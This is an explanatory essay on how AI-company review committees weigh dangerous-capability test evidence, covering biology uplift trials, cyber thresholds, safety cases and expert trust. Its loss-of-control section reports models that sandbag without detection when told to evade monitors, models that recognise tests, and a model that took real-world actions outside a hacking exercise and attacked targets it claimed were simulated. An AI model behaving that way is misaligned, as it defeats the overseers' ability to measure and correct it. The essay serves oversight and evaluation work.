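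In every field, a reviewer has to infer possible harm from test scores. Testers measure what a model did on a set of tasks, while a capability threshold describes what people, or the model itself, could do in the world. OpenAI calls its automated tests "proxies" for its thresholds. In its Frontier Governance Framework, it says some tests can help show that a model is below a threshold, but passing them does not establish that the model is above it. Some results are more relevant to a threshold than others. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), OpenAI's safety document for a model it introduced in November, lists biology tests for the High threshold separately from those for the Critical one, and lists other results only as "informational".

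### Biology: from exam questions to the laboratory bench

A written test is the easiest evidence to gather. Experts write questions about pathogens or laboratory work, many of them multiple-choice, and testers compare the model's score with human specialists' scores. Models do very well on these tests. techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report* summarises findings from the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests frontier models. By the end of 2025, AISI put the models' knowledge of chemistry and biology "well beyond PhD-level expertise".

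A model's score on a virology test suggests danger only if a person with bad intentions would know what to ask, notice a wrong answer, and be able to carry out the right one by hand. A virologist is useful to a review body mainly because they know which steps people fail at. A middling score on questions about the step where graduate students usually fail may be much stronger evidence of danger than a perfect score on questions about steps that any textbook explains.

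Expert red-teaming gets closer to real use. Specialists question the model at length, try to extract dangerous help and judge how good it is. They can spot small errors that an automated marker might miss but that would ruin an otherwise convincing plan. But specialists also correct the model's mistakes without thinking and ask follow-up questions a beginner would never think of, so they may overestimate how much help a novice could get. Reviewers need to know who the specialists were, how long they spent, and whether they compared the model with an ordinary search engine.

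An uplift trial directly measures how much a model helps beginners. Researchers give some people a model, withhold it from others, and compare their results. Some trials are done entirely on a computer. For *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), researchers recruited 10 people from fields such as English and philosophy to answer written questions over two months, and 47 people with scientific backgrounds and programming experience for longer coding tasks. This design shows whether novices can get good answers out of a model, but not whether they could do lab work such as keeping cells alive.

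*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested that in a real laboratory. It was the largest and longest randomised trial of its kind when published in February 2026. The researchers recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with no more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for up to 39 four-hour sessions. The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. The other 76 had only the internet.

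The trial had five tasks that together modeled making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a common gene-delivery virus in place of a dangerous one. Participants had some choice over which tasks to attempt, but they had to succeed at growing cells before they could try to produce the virus. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them. The main measure, which the researchers registered in advance, was the share of participants who completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus.

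| Share who succeeded | With AI models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Core tasks, as the researchers assumed when planning | 40.4% | 18.8% |
| Core tasks, as experts and skilled forecasters predicted | 27.0% | 12.0% |
| Core tasks, actual result | 5.2% (4 people) | 6.6% (5 people) |
| Growing cells, actual result | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Growing cells, regular attenders only | 79.7% | 62.5% |

The models gave no detectable advantage on the main measure. The difference on the cell-growing task narrowly missed statistical significance for the full group but reached it among regular attenders. Hong and colleagues then pooled all five tasks in an analysis they had not planned in advance. They estimated that AI help made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 (a hindrance) to 2.62.

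Two competent reviewers could draw opposite conclusions from this trial. One would point out that almost all the novices failed, even with free use of unfiltered models in a fully equipped laboratory. Those with AI models found YouTube more helpful than any single model, and the models often gave them wrong DNA sequences and reagents. A real plot would be harder still, because the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials and simplified some of the tasks. This reviewer would conclude that the danger was much smaller than it had seemed from the written tests and from the forecasts of experts, who expected more than a quarter of the AI group to succeed.

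The other reviewer would reply that nine successes among 153 people are too few to be very reassuring. Hong and colleagues calculate that their trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds of success on the core tasks. The AI group also got further, as more of its members reached 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, and on average they mastered cell growth about six days sooner. Many did not use the models well, as 40% never uploaded an image. The models date from mid-2025 and are now several generations old. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as an estimate of the worst case.

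The worried reading seems to be the better guide to the models of late 2026, though the reassuring one is a good reason for caution about written tests. Choosing between them takes some statistics and some laboratory experience, but neither settles whether a 1.4-fold increase is "meaningful" help, which is the term OpenAI's High threshold depends on. Multiplying a tiny chance by 1.4 may change little if very few people ever try to make a biological weapon, but a tool that helps people get further could matter a great deal if many try and most give up early. People who study terrorism know the most about this, and many of them work for governments. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that the field has no consensus on what counts as meaningful uplift.

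A careful reviewer would also check whether a trial's participants match the people described in the threshold. OpenAI's threshold compares a model with the tools available in 2021, and the trial's internet-only group is a reasonable stand-in for that baseline. But the threshold describes novices with "a basic relevant technical background", while half of the trial's participants came from outside the biological sciences. A company could therefore cite the trial as evidence about its threshold even though the people the threshold describes might have done better.

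### Nuclear weapons: the answers are secret

A company can hardly begin to collect evidence of this kind about nuclear weapons. OpenAI writes in its Frontier Governance Framework that their development "cannot be fully studied outside of a classified context", because much of the necessary knowledge is secret. Testers can ask a model about the secret parts without a security clearance, but they need one to grade the answers, and then they may not be free to explain the grades.

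OpenAI has no nuclear threshold for its reviewers to apply. The Preparedness Framework places nuclear and radiological risks in a "Research Category", which means OpenAI studies them but has not set High and Critical levels for them. The newer framework includes them among the risks the law requires OpenAI to manage, but the upper two tiers of the relevant scale describe only biological and chemical threats.

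OpenAI looks to the government for the knowledge it lacks. If a model could significantly help someone develop a nuclear threat undetected, OpenAI plans to strengthen its safeguards "in consultation with appropriate US government actors". It also promises to work with national security officials on how to assess the risk. In such a partnership, the company can supply the model and the computing power, while officials with security clearances question the model, compare its answers with what they know, and report a conclusion. In its passages on nuclear risk, OpenAI does not name an agency or give one a vote on release.

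A committee without security clearances can still see how often the model refuses questions about building weapons, which OpenAI measures. It can take some comfort from publicly known physical barriers, such as the difficulty of obtaining fissile material. It can also learn whether the officials are worried, but not why, which limits what it can do about the problem. For instance, a refusal test covers only the questions that someone thought to include. If an innocent-looking question about materials or engineering mattered, only a person with classified knowledge would think to add it.

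Even when officials report no concern, the committee cannot tell from that conclusion how thorough their examination was. It can ask how many hours they spent, whether they tested the final version of the model with its safeguards off, and whether they would be allowed to tell the company about a bad result. Appointing one director with a security clearance would be of limited help, because that director could not share the reasons for the officials' conclusion with colleagues who lack clearance.

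### Cybersecurity: firm results and elastic words

A cybersecurity reviewer is better placed because the evidence is much easier to check. An attack on a test system either works or fails, and another specialist can repeat it the same day without endangering anyone. The hard part is interpreting the wording of the threshold.

Under the Preparedness Framework, a model with suitable tools is Critical if it can produce working zero-day exploits "of all severity levels" against many "hardened" critical systems in actual use, and do so "without human intervention". A zero-day exploit attacks a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about. A model is also Critical if, starting from no more than a broad goal, it can invent a new way to attack "hardened targets" and carry the attack out from start to finish. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework repeats both conditions almost word for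 word. OpenAI based its Critical rating of Astra on benchmarks and expert-led assessments.

Few of these terms have a fixed meaning. "Hardened" describes a system whose owners have closed the easy ways in, which is a matter of degree. A current web browser is hardened, a neglected hospital server is not, and most systems are somewhere in between. Reviewers also have to distinguish the "hardened" targets in the Critical definition from the "reasonably hardened" ones that a High model can automate attacks on. The distinction matters because only a Critical rating can halt a model's development. Someone has to look at the systems a model defeated and decide which description fits, and only a person who has attacked or defended comparable systems can do that with much confidence.

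"All severity levels" is also awkward. The sensible reading is that the flaws a model finds must include the most severe kind. Read literally, the phrase would keep a model below Critical if it found only the most devastating flaws and missed trivial ones, which OpenAI surely does not intend. But specialists grade a flaw by what an attacker gains from it, and two moderate flaws can add up to a severe one when an attacker uses them in sequence. A reviewer has to decide whether such a chain counts as a severe flaw.

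To apply the words "many" and "critical systems", a reviewer must judge how far a result on one system applies to others. A browser is critical because billions of people depend on it, while a power station's control system is critical in a different sense. The two run different software, and their owners repair it at very different speeds. Success against one is some evidence about the other, but an engineer who has worked on industrial equipment could judge the strength of that evidence better than a machine learning researcher could. The reviewer must also interpret "without human intervention" when a person chose the target and built the tools that the model used.

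Reviewers should know that a model's benchmark score may partly reflect memorized answers, because published solutions can end up in its training data. Specialists call this contamination, and OpenAI built a newer set of problems for Astra because of it. A director with no training in security could ask about contamination, but judging whether the new problems were hard enough would take an expert.

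Once a model is shown to have a dangerous ability, a reviewer needs further knowledge to judge whether it could lead to a catastrophe. A model that can find a flaw for an attacker can also find it for the company that will repair it, so the danger depends on which side acts first. OpenAI worries about models it rates High because they might upset the balance between attack and defence. The people who run hospitals, banks and power grids know how long their repairs take, but a test of the model does not measure this.

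### Automated research and loss of control: the model may recognise the test

AI companies should be most competent at judging whether AI can do AI research, since that is their own work. OpenAI rates a model High in this area if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. It rates a model Critical if the model can fully automate the research. Signs of that would be an agent better than any human research scientist, or a full generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months.

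The reviewers have watched this work closely for years, but the comparison is difficult even for them because they must estimate how fast their colleagues would work without tools that everyone now uses. The colleagues' own impressions may be unreliable. The measure of speed also arrives late, since a company that has observed a fivefold acceleration for several months has already lived with the consequences for that long.

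OpenAI is concerned that such a speed-up could produce new abilities faster than people can check them, including abilities that help a model escape human control. To judge the risk of losing control, reviewers need evidence about what a model tends to do as well as what it can do. This evidence can mislead because a model, unlike a virus culture, may behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested.

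Researchers call this recognition *evaluation awareness*. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes the signs of it that the institute sees in pre-release tests. In 96% of runs in one such test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a report on the findings by the Chinese news site 凤凰网.

A model can consider that it is being tested and still act exactly as it would have anyway, which is what Anthropic trains its models to do, so this figure does not mean that 96% of the test was worthless. A reviewer needs to know how far the suspicion changes the model's behaviour, and in which direction. Anthropic's own measure is closer to this. Investigators examined the model's internal activity and judged that awareness of a test had shaped a substantive choice in 43% of the transcripts from an automated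 audit, compared with between 32% and 36% for earlier models. But cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a post on the forum LessWrong, that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how the awareness changed what the model did. Without one, a committee does not know how much to discount a reassuring result.

Specialists can disagree about why a model behaved well in a test. In the summer of 2026, AISI gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network and left the model's internet access on. In nine of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Newer models behaved better in follow-up tests. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026)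 reported that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether this was because of improved training or because the newer models realised they were being tested. A director who read only that the newer models had behaved better would not know about this disagreement.

Awareness can also make bad results look more innocent than they are. If a model attacks someone in a test and its written reasoning says the victim is simulated, a developer may be tempted to dismiss the attack as play-acting. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated one such incident for AISI and found that the model often gave invalid reasons for believing its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, asked directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. They recommend that evaluators treat such behaviour as important evidence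 even when the model appears to think that nothing is real. Reviewers who did not know about this work could easily accept the play-acting excuse.

*Sandbagging*, a model's deliberate underperformance on a test, is a more direct threat to the evidence because it could make a dangerous model look harmless in any domain. OpenAI tested for it by instructing GPT-6 Astra to evade its monitors. *Safety overview* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the model could then underperform strategically without being detected, and that its written reasoning was less useful for monitoring than its predecessor's. OpenAI points out that these findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to hide, and that in its other tests Astra respected safety restrictions better than the previous model. The findings therefore show that Astra can sandbag, but not that it did so when OpenAI measured its skills in biology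 or hacking. Even so, this ability makes a low score weaker evidence of safety.

OpenAI plans to respond to sandbagging either by finding a testing method that overcomes it or by relying on a cautious upper estimate from results in which the model did not sandbag. Both require someone to tell when a model is holding back, which is still a research problem. AISI ran an exercise in 2025 to compare ten detection methods, and its *Technical primer* (2026) describes the effectiveness and limits of many monitoring techniques as "poorly understood". The problem may be getting worse. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, May 2026) draws on expert interviews to describe how the methods for overseeing AI could decay. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, December 2026) found that many of the properties these methods depend on were weakening,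 some faster than AISI had expected.

A model belongs in OpenAI's highest tier for loss of control if, among other things, monitoring it "cannot reliably detect or rule out evasion of human control". A reviewer would therefore have to recognise this tier from tests that, by definition, are no longer reliable. OpenAI reasonably calls most of this scale exploratory.

Because no single test settles the matter, companies assemble long arguments. The misalignment section of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) rests on eight main claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that undetected misalignment that is both severe and pervasive is very unlikely, and that the company has thought of enough of the ways things could go wrong. A reviewer has to judge whether each claim is plausible and how the claims depend on each other. If models recognise tests more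 often than Anthropic believes, which the report lists as a possible limitation, the claims about covert capabilities and undetected misalignment both become weaker. Multiplying their separate probabilities would then understate the risk.

Few people can assess an argument like this, and even they need more than the document. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined the argument for METR, a nonprofit that specialises in evaluating frontier models, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked from the company's internal report alone and called their review "relatively lightweight".

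### What "cannot rule out" makes easier

OpenAI partly addresses this doubt by treating a threshold as crossed when it cannot rule that out. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced in August that the company could not rule out that Astra was Critical. Several weeks later, the company concluded that the model was Critical.

Scientists normally assume that a treatment has no effect until the data show otherwise, but under this rule the company assumes that the danger is there until the data exclude it. In the laboratory trial, the AI group's success rate on the core tasks was 0.79 times that of the internet group, with a 95% range from 0.24 to 2.62. Suppose a company had set its threshold at a doubling of a novice's chances (OpenAI's threshold has no such number). The trial found no effect by the usual standard, but the rule would require the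 company to treat the threshold as crossed, because the range includes a doubling.

A reviewer could reach that cautious conclusion without knowing any virology. Two experts who interpreted the trial differently could still agree that it did not rule out a doubling, so the committee would not have to decide which of them was right. The rule also gives a company a reason to pay for better studies, since a model can never be cleared on the basis of a small or poorly run one.

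Reviewers still need some expertise. A low score rules out a danger only if the testers drew out the model's full ability and the model was not sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming. Reviewers who have never heard of sandbagging, or who don't realise that the testers used weak tools, will treat the low score as conclusive. They will see no doubt, so they will not apply the rule. A committee needs at least one person who knows how tests go wrong and is willing to delay a launch over a danger that might not exist.

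The rule helps much less with the next decision, whether the safeguards are good enough. In December 2025 the British government announced, in *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, that the safeguards of every system AISI had tested could still be bypassed. If a company had to rule out any failure of its safeguards, it could not release a dangerous model. So reviewers have to decide how much chance of failure to accept.

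OpenAI's written standard, that safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, gives reviewers little help. The AI safety newsletter ailabwatch, in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, objected that this "doesn't really say anything", since it would suit any level of danger equally well. OpenAI does make the standard more definite by requiring its staff to choose a measure for each safeguard and a score it must reach. But a reviewer still has to know whether that score is high enough.

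A reviewer needs different knowledge to judge different safeguards. If OpenAI argues that users cannot trick the model into helping, the reviewer needs to understand how people attack such protections. If it argues that monitors will catch a malicious user in time, the reviewer needs to know how much time there is. A criminal who uses a model to attack hundreds of companies may give the monitors many chances, whereas someone making a pathogen might need only a few good answers. If the company restricts the model to people it trusts, the reviewer needs to know how strong its identity checks are, which matters more than anything about the model.

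Reviewers must also interpret the measurements. AISI's testers took several hours to find a general method of defeating one model's safeguards, compared with minutes for the previous generation. That is roughly a 40-fold improvement, but the testers were skilled professionals. The same safeguards might make an impatient amateur give up but delay a government's hackers by only a few hours. How strong they need to be depends on who is likely to attack them and how much the model would help someone who got through. A company that has applied the "cannot rule out" rule has acted before knowing how much the model would help. Its reviewers may have to decide whether several hours of expert effort is enough protection for a model that might raise a novice's chances slightly or several times over.

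## Can a committee judge evidence it could not have produced?

Most members of a review committee could not have run the tests they read about, so they have to decide how far to believe the people who did. Philosophers call this the novice/expert problem. Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asked whether someone who remains a novice can have good reason to trust one expert over another when the two disagree. The philosopher John Hardwig had argued that a layperson's trust in an expert is necessarily blind. Goldman replied that a novice who lacks an expert's reasons may still have grounds for thinking those reasons are good.

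He listed five kinds of evidence that could supply such grounds: the experts' arguments, their interests and biases, their track records, appraisals by people qualified to rate them (including formal credentials), and the number of other experts who agree with them. His novices are people such as jurors, who watch strangers disagree. On a company committee, the experts and the people judging them work for the same employer, and the experts may not disagree openly.

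### Goldman's evidence inside a company

An expert's argument contains some statements that only another expert could check, which Goldman calls esoteric, and others that anyone could check. A committee member who knows no biology can't tell whether a model's advice on growing a virus would work, but can find out how many hours the testers spent on the question. A novice can also watch how experts handle each other's objections. If one expert rebuts every point and the other rebuts none, Goldman takes that as a modest sign of who knows more, though he warns that well-coached speakers can give the same impression. Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, gives this evidence very little weight, because a well-prepared debater will look better than a real expert who debates badly.

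In a company, the committee may hear only one side anyway. If OpenAI's biologists argued while drafting a Capabilities Report, the Safety Advisory Group may see only the wording they settled on. Anthropic has tried to supply the other side. In 2025 it released *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, on the risk of sabotage by its models, with two reviews, one by its own Alignment Stress-Testing Team and one by METR. In the report, the core team largely agreed with the reviews but did not endorse every concern in them. Someone who reads all three documents can see where specialists differ, which is the situation Goldman wrote about.

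An expert's interests are often the easiest thing for an outsider to discover. Goldman cites Friedberg and colleagues (1999), who compared published studies of new cancer drugs. Of the studies with nonprofit sponsors, 38% reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Companies may have sponsored studies of the more promising drugs, so bias need not explain the whole gap, but a reader would still want to know who paid. Knowing this helps a novice choose between an expert with a stake and one without. It helps a company committee much less, because all its experts work for the firm that wants to sell the model. Their shared interest gives the committee a reason to discount the whole report, but not to believe one colleague over another. The exception is a colleague who argues against their own interest, such as a biologist who asks for a delay that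 will make them unpopular, and the committee should give that person extra attention.

Goldman thought an expert's past record might be the best evidence for deciding whether to trust them. Only an astronomer can say today whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a given date in 2130, but anyone there on the day will be able to see whether the astronomer was right. Committee members have an advantage over jurors here, since they may have worked with the same specialists for years. But the record often covers the wrong questions. In Levy's example, new brake pads that work show that the mechanic can fit brake pads, but not that you needed new ones. Similarly, six months without a catastrophe after a release are weak evidence that the committee was right to approve the model, because a catastrophe in that time was unlikely even if the approval was a mistake.

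A company can build a more useful record by asking its specialists for predictions it can soon check, such as how long outsiders will take to break a new safeguard. The laboratory trial of mid-2025 models has already tested one such prediction, and experts and skilled forecasters greatly overestimated how many novices would succeed with AI help. A committee that knew this would be slower to accept a confident forecast of the same kind, whether alarming or reassuring.

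Many people at AI companies have strong credentials, but often in the wrong field. Philosophers call it *epistemic trespassing* when an expert in one subject relies on their own judgment to settle a question in another. Levy argues that trespassers are usually unreliable. AI companies seem especially prone to trespassing because their senior people are so accomplished in machine learning. A famous researcher who dismisses a junior biologist's concern may do more damage than a layperson would, since nobody in the room is likely to object.

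Levy argues more broadly that novices can't apply any of Goldman's criteria well without the expertise they lack. He thinks people use the criteria to extend trust they already have, for example from a university to its graduates. On this view, a committee that trusts its safety team will read the team's arguments, credentials and record in the team's favour, and applying the criteria won't reveal whether that trust is misplaced. His argument is persuasive about the public controversies he discusses, such as climate change, where some parties work hard to confuse outsiders, but less so about a committee that can order another experiment and question the staff who ran the last one. Levy also concedes in a footnote that choosing between competing answers arguably takes less expertise than finding one.

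The last of Goldman's criteria, agreement, is the easiest for a company to produce. Five senior people can sign the same report in an afternoon. Goldman compares this sort of consensus to a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes, so that counting the followers adds nothing. Suppose expert X has concluded that a model is below a threshold, and Y then agrees. Y's agreement is further evidence only if

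P(Y agrees | X says "below", and the model is below) > P(Y agrees | X says "below", and the model is above).

If Y is as likely to agree with X when X is wrong as when X is right, Goldman calls Y a "non-discriminating reflector" of X, and Y's opinion should not change anyone's mind. Coady (2023), in *When experts disagree*, objects that Goldman's principle is not true in general and that his formal argument depends on an illegitimate assumption. But the arithmetic holds whenever the two probabilities are equal. It is therefore useful for a committee to ask whether the second person to sign would have noticed if the first was wrong.

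### What a negative test result is worth

A hypothetical example shows how much this matters. Suppose that, before testing, a model has a 20% chance of being over a capability threshold. The test catches 70% of models that are over it and gives a false alarm for 10% of those that are not. The model tests negative.

Of 1,000 models in this position, 200 would be over the threshold, and the test would miss 60 of them. The other 800 would be below it, and the test would correctly clear 720. So 780 models would get a negative result, and 60 of those, or 7.7%, would be dangerous. Bayes' rule gives the same figure as (0.2 × 0.3) / (0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.9).

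| What the committee has | Chance that the model is over the threshold |
|---|---|
| No test yet | 20% |
| One negative result from a test that catches 70% | 7.7% |
| One negative result after weak elicitation, so that the test catches 30% | 16.3% |
| The first negative result, and a second person who reads the same report and agrees | 7.7% |
| The first negative result, and a negative result from an independent test of the same quality | 2.7% |

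In the third row, the testers used poor tools or gave up too early, so the test misses 140 of the 200 dangerous models instead of 60. The committee sees the same "negative" result but has learned very little from it. How much a negative result means depends on the detection rate, which the committee can't learn from the result. If one specialist argued for a detection rate of 70% and another for 30%, and the committee couldn't choose between them, it would face a risk of about 12%.

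The second test reduces the risk so much because it catches 42 of the 60 models that the first test missed, leaving 18 among the 666 models that pass both. This depends on the two tests failing for different reasons. If the same team runs both with the same weak tools, the second might catch only a fifth of the models the first missed, and the risk would fall only to 6.9%.

A second reader's agreement with a report adds no evidence if they would have agreed whether or not it was right. Goldman allows that agreement does add evidence when someone hears an expert's reasons, looks for flaws the expert never considered and still agrees. A reader who would notice if the testers had used a version of the model that still refused dangerous requests is therefore useful, though few generalists would know to look for this.

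### Why a non-expert committee might still work

Courts have long let people without technical training judge technical evidence. Goldman recounts that from 1923 to 1993, the test for admitting scientific testimony in American law was whether the expert's method had "gained general acceptance" in its field. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1993), the Supreme Court gave judges four criteria to weigh instead: whether the method can be tested, whether it has been peer reviewed, how often it goes wrong, and whether it is generally accepted. A judge can ask about all four without being able to do the science, and the committee in the example needed to ask how often the method goes wrong. Company boards likewise approve drugs and dams on the advice of doctors and engineers.

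A review committee also has powers that a juror lacks. It can look up an expert's record, which Goldman points out a juror can't do, and it can call in another specialist or postpone its decision. Besides, part of the decision isn't scientific. Virologists can estimate how much a model raises a novice's chances of making a pathogen, but their training gives them no special authority on how much risk the public should bear.

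The committee can make its task easier by demanding a *safety case*, the structured argument that Google DeepMind's framework already requires for its most capable models. Safety cases entered formal use in Britain's nuclear industry in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into four parts. The objectives define what would count as safe enough, for instance less than a one in ten million chance per year of an event that kills 1,000 people. The arguments break the objectives into smaller claims, the evidence supports each claim, and the scope sets out the conditions under which the safety case holds.

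In a safety case, the developer has to explain why its test results are sufficient evidence that a system is safe, rather than leaving reviewers to work out what the results imply. The reviewers start by assuming that the system is unsafe, and the developer has to persuade them otherwise. They can check each step of the argument by asking whether the conclusion would follow if the smaller claims were true, which depends more on logic than on knowledge of a field such as virology. Buhl and colleagues recommend that reviewers also spot-check the evidence for those claims, for example by repeating some of the tests. They acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although most practitioners in other industries consider them effective.

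### Who chooses the tests, writes the summary and sets the deadline

The comparison with courts leaves out much of what makes courts work. In a trial, each side picks its own experts and attacks the other's, and the judge controls the timetable. In a company, the people who build the model usually choose the tests, write the summary and set the deadline. An intelligent, sceptical committee can still approve a dangerous model, because all its questions are about material those people selected.

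Choosing the tests gives them the most influence. A generalist can question a test in the report but will rarely notice that an important one is missing. Selective reporting can also make a good test nearly worthless. Suppose, in the illustrative example, that the team ran three independent tests, each as accurate as the first, and showed the committee only one negative result. A model over the threshold would produce at least one negative result about 66% of the time, so the real risk would be 14.1%, while the committee would calculate 7.7%. This can happen without anyone lying, because a team that believes its model is safe may blame an alarming result on a faulty test and repeat the test until it comes back negative.

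Feakins and colleagues use the term "paper safety" for safety cases that merely confirm what everyone already believed. They object that AI companies' safety cases mostly concern the moment of release, when companies tend to argue that testers found nothing wrong. Aircraft engineers, by contrast, argue that an aeroplane is safe because of choices they made throughout its design, with test flights as only one part of the argument. A committee that first sees a safety case in the week of the launch can't ask for a different design.

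Britain's Royal Air Force had a safety case for its Nimrod patrol aircraft, written by the contractor BAE Systems for the Ministry of Defence, when one of them, XV230, was lost over Afghanistan in 2006. The official inquiry, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), found that the document was full of errors and had missed the key dangers, though it had taken nearly four years and more than £400,000 to produce. A passage quoted in London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance* blames a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. According to the inquiry's findings, reprinted in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod XV230*, the ministry's team gave the project to a relatively junior person and failed to read BAE's reports carefully. The inquiry also regretted that the ministry and its adviser QinetiQ "did not ask some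 intelligent questions", as quoted in Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities*.

The Nimrod case is evidence against trusting a document merely because it exists, but it doesn't show that only experts can review one. A generalist can read carefully and ask intelligent questions. The ministry's reviewers seem to have failed partly because they already believed the aircraft was safe. Reviewers could easily make the same mistake at an AI company whose last several models caused no disaster.

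Deadlines make all of this worse. Anthropic's pilot report was an unusually open exercise, but its writers left some disagreements with reviewers unresolved because they thought it more important to publish promptly. AI-written documents add a newer difficulty. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) points out that a good safety case used to be sufficient evidence that the people who wrote it understood the system. An AI model can now write a coherent safety case even when nobody at the company fully understands the system.

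### What a generalist can check

The best available test of how well careful outsiders can judge a developer's evidence is a review of Google DeepMind's published safety case for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. DeepMind argued that the model could not cause severe harm by *scheming*, which means secretly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. For that, the model would need both the stealth of a highly skilled human and a basic awareness of its own situation, and DeepMind's tests indicated that it lacked them. Six reviewers, mostly from a volunteer-style taskforce run by Arcadia Impact, each spent about a day a week on this argument for three months. They reported the results in Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*.

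The reviewers needed no knowledge of machine learning to make several of their most damaging findings. The safety case did not define "severe harm". It covered "internal deployment" without saying whether this meant DeepMind or all of Google, which has roughly 185,000 employees. The reviewers couldn't tell whether anyone had used the document to decide on a release or it was only research. DeepMind also claimed that human employees under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. It described its support for this claim as "threat modelling and examples", but the reviewers found no formal threat modelling or worked examples in the paper.

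They then disputed the claim with two cases that any newspaper reader might remember. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012, a bad software release at the trading firm Knight Capital caused 45 minutes of mistaken orders, and the firm lost more than $460 million. Neither failure involved stealth, so a model with access to important systems might not need stealth to do similar damage.

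Other findings did require specialists. The reviewers judged that DeepMind's tests gave moderate support to the claim that the model performed poorly on those particular tasks, but only weak support to the claim that it lacked the same abilities in real use. They noticed that the stealth tests overlapped, and so provided less independent evidence than their number suggested, and that DeepMind had not ruled out sandbagging. They considered putting numbers on the strength of the evidence, as in the illustrative example, but decided that the estimates would be too subjective and the tests too interdependent. A committee should therefore use such calculations to identify which assumption matters most, and be suspicious of anyone who offers an exact figure for the risk.

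Between them, the six had expertise in safety engineering, machine learning and AI testing. They held DeepMind to the standard for a deployment decision, which may be harsh if the document was only research. They also praised the document as unusually explicit. Still, their work suggests how a committee could divide the labour.

| Part of the safety case | What a generalist can check | What needs a specialist |
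|---|---|---|
| The claim | Does it define the harm, the system and the users? Which decision does it support? | Does the threshold match a realistic route to harm? |
| The tests | Who chose them, and did the team leave any results out? Did it test the version it will release? | Did the testers draw out the model's full ability? Could it be sandbagging? |
| The evidence | Does the cited evidence exist? Do several results come from one source? | How strongly does it support the claim? Would two tests fail for the same reason? |
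| The argument | Does the conclusion follow? Are there counterexamples from ordinary life? | Is a technical step wrong or missing? |
| The doubts | Who disagreed, and what would change the team's mind? | How serious are the doubts that remain? |

A generalist has to rely on someone else for the right-hand column. In their work on understanding, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues call this reliance "warranted deference" when the decision-maker can explain what part the evidence plays in the argument and why the people behind it deserve trust. They propose that decision-makers show they understand a safety case by reasoning through it, explaining it in their own words, predicting what would happen if some of the evidence turned out to be weaker, challenging it, and saying how it would have to change. In one exercise, the decision-maker defends the case aloud without help from an AI system.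 The researchers devised such exercises for an imaginary robotics company but do not yet know whether the exercises distinguish people who understand from people who don't.

They also ask each decision-maker to list what they do not understand and to mark whether the decision depends on it. Some gaps are harmless, such as not knowing how the software recorded the answers to a biology test. But in the illustrative example, a director who couldn't tell whether the test caught 70% of dangerous models or 30% would not know whether the remaining risk was about 8% or about 16%. If approval depended on that difference, the director would have to find a specialist they had good reason to trust or decline to approve the release.

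## When have internal reviews been bypassed, overruled or disbanded?

An internal review body can stop a release only if the company asks for its approval first and accepts a refusal. In the best-known failures of internal review, the company apparently did not do one or the other. Most of these cases became public through leaks, resignations or lawsuits, so much of the evidence comes from people with a grievance, and the companies dispute a good deal of it. Several cases concern ordinary harms, such as bad advice from a chatbot, and have little to do with the catastrophic risks in safety frameworks. They are still useful evidence of how a company treats reviewers who could delay or block a product.

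### A trial the safety board heard about later

Before OpenAI had a Safety Advisory Group, it shared a review body, the Deployment Safety Board, with Microsoft, its largest investor. Microsoft wrote in a 2023 policy document that the two companies had defined capability thresholds that triggered a review before a model's first release or its "downstream deployment". Microsoft dated the board's procedures to 2021 and listed GPT-4 among the models the board had reviewed.

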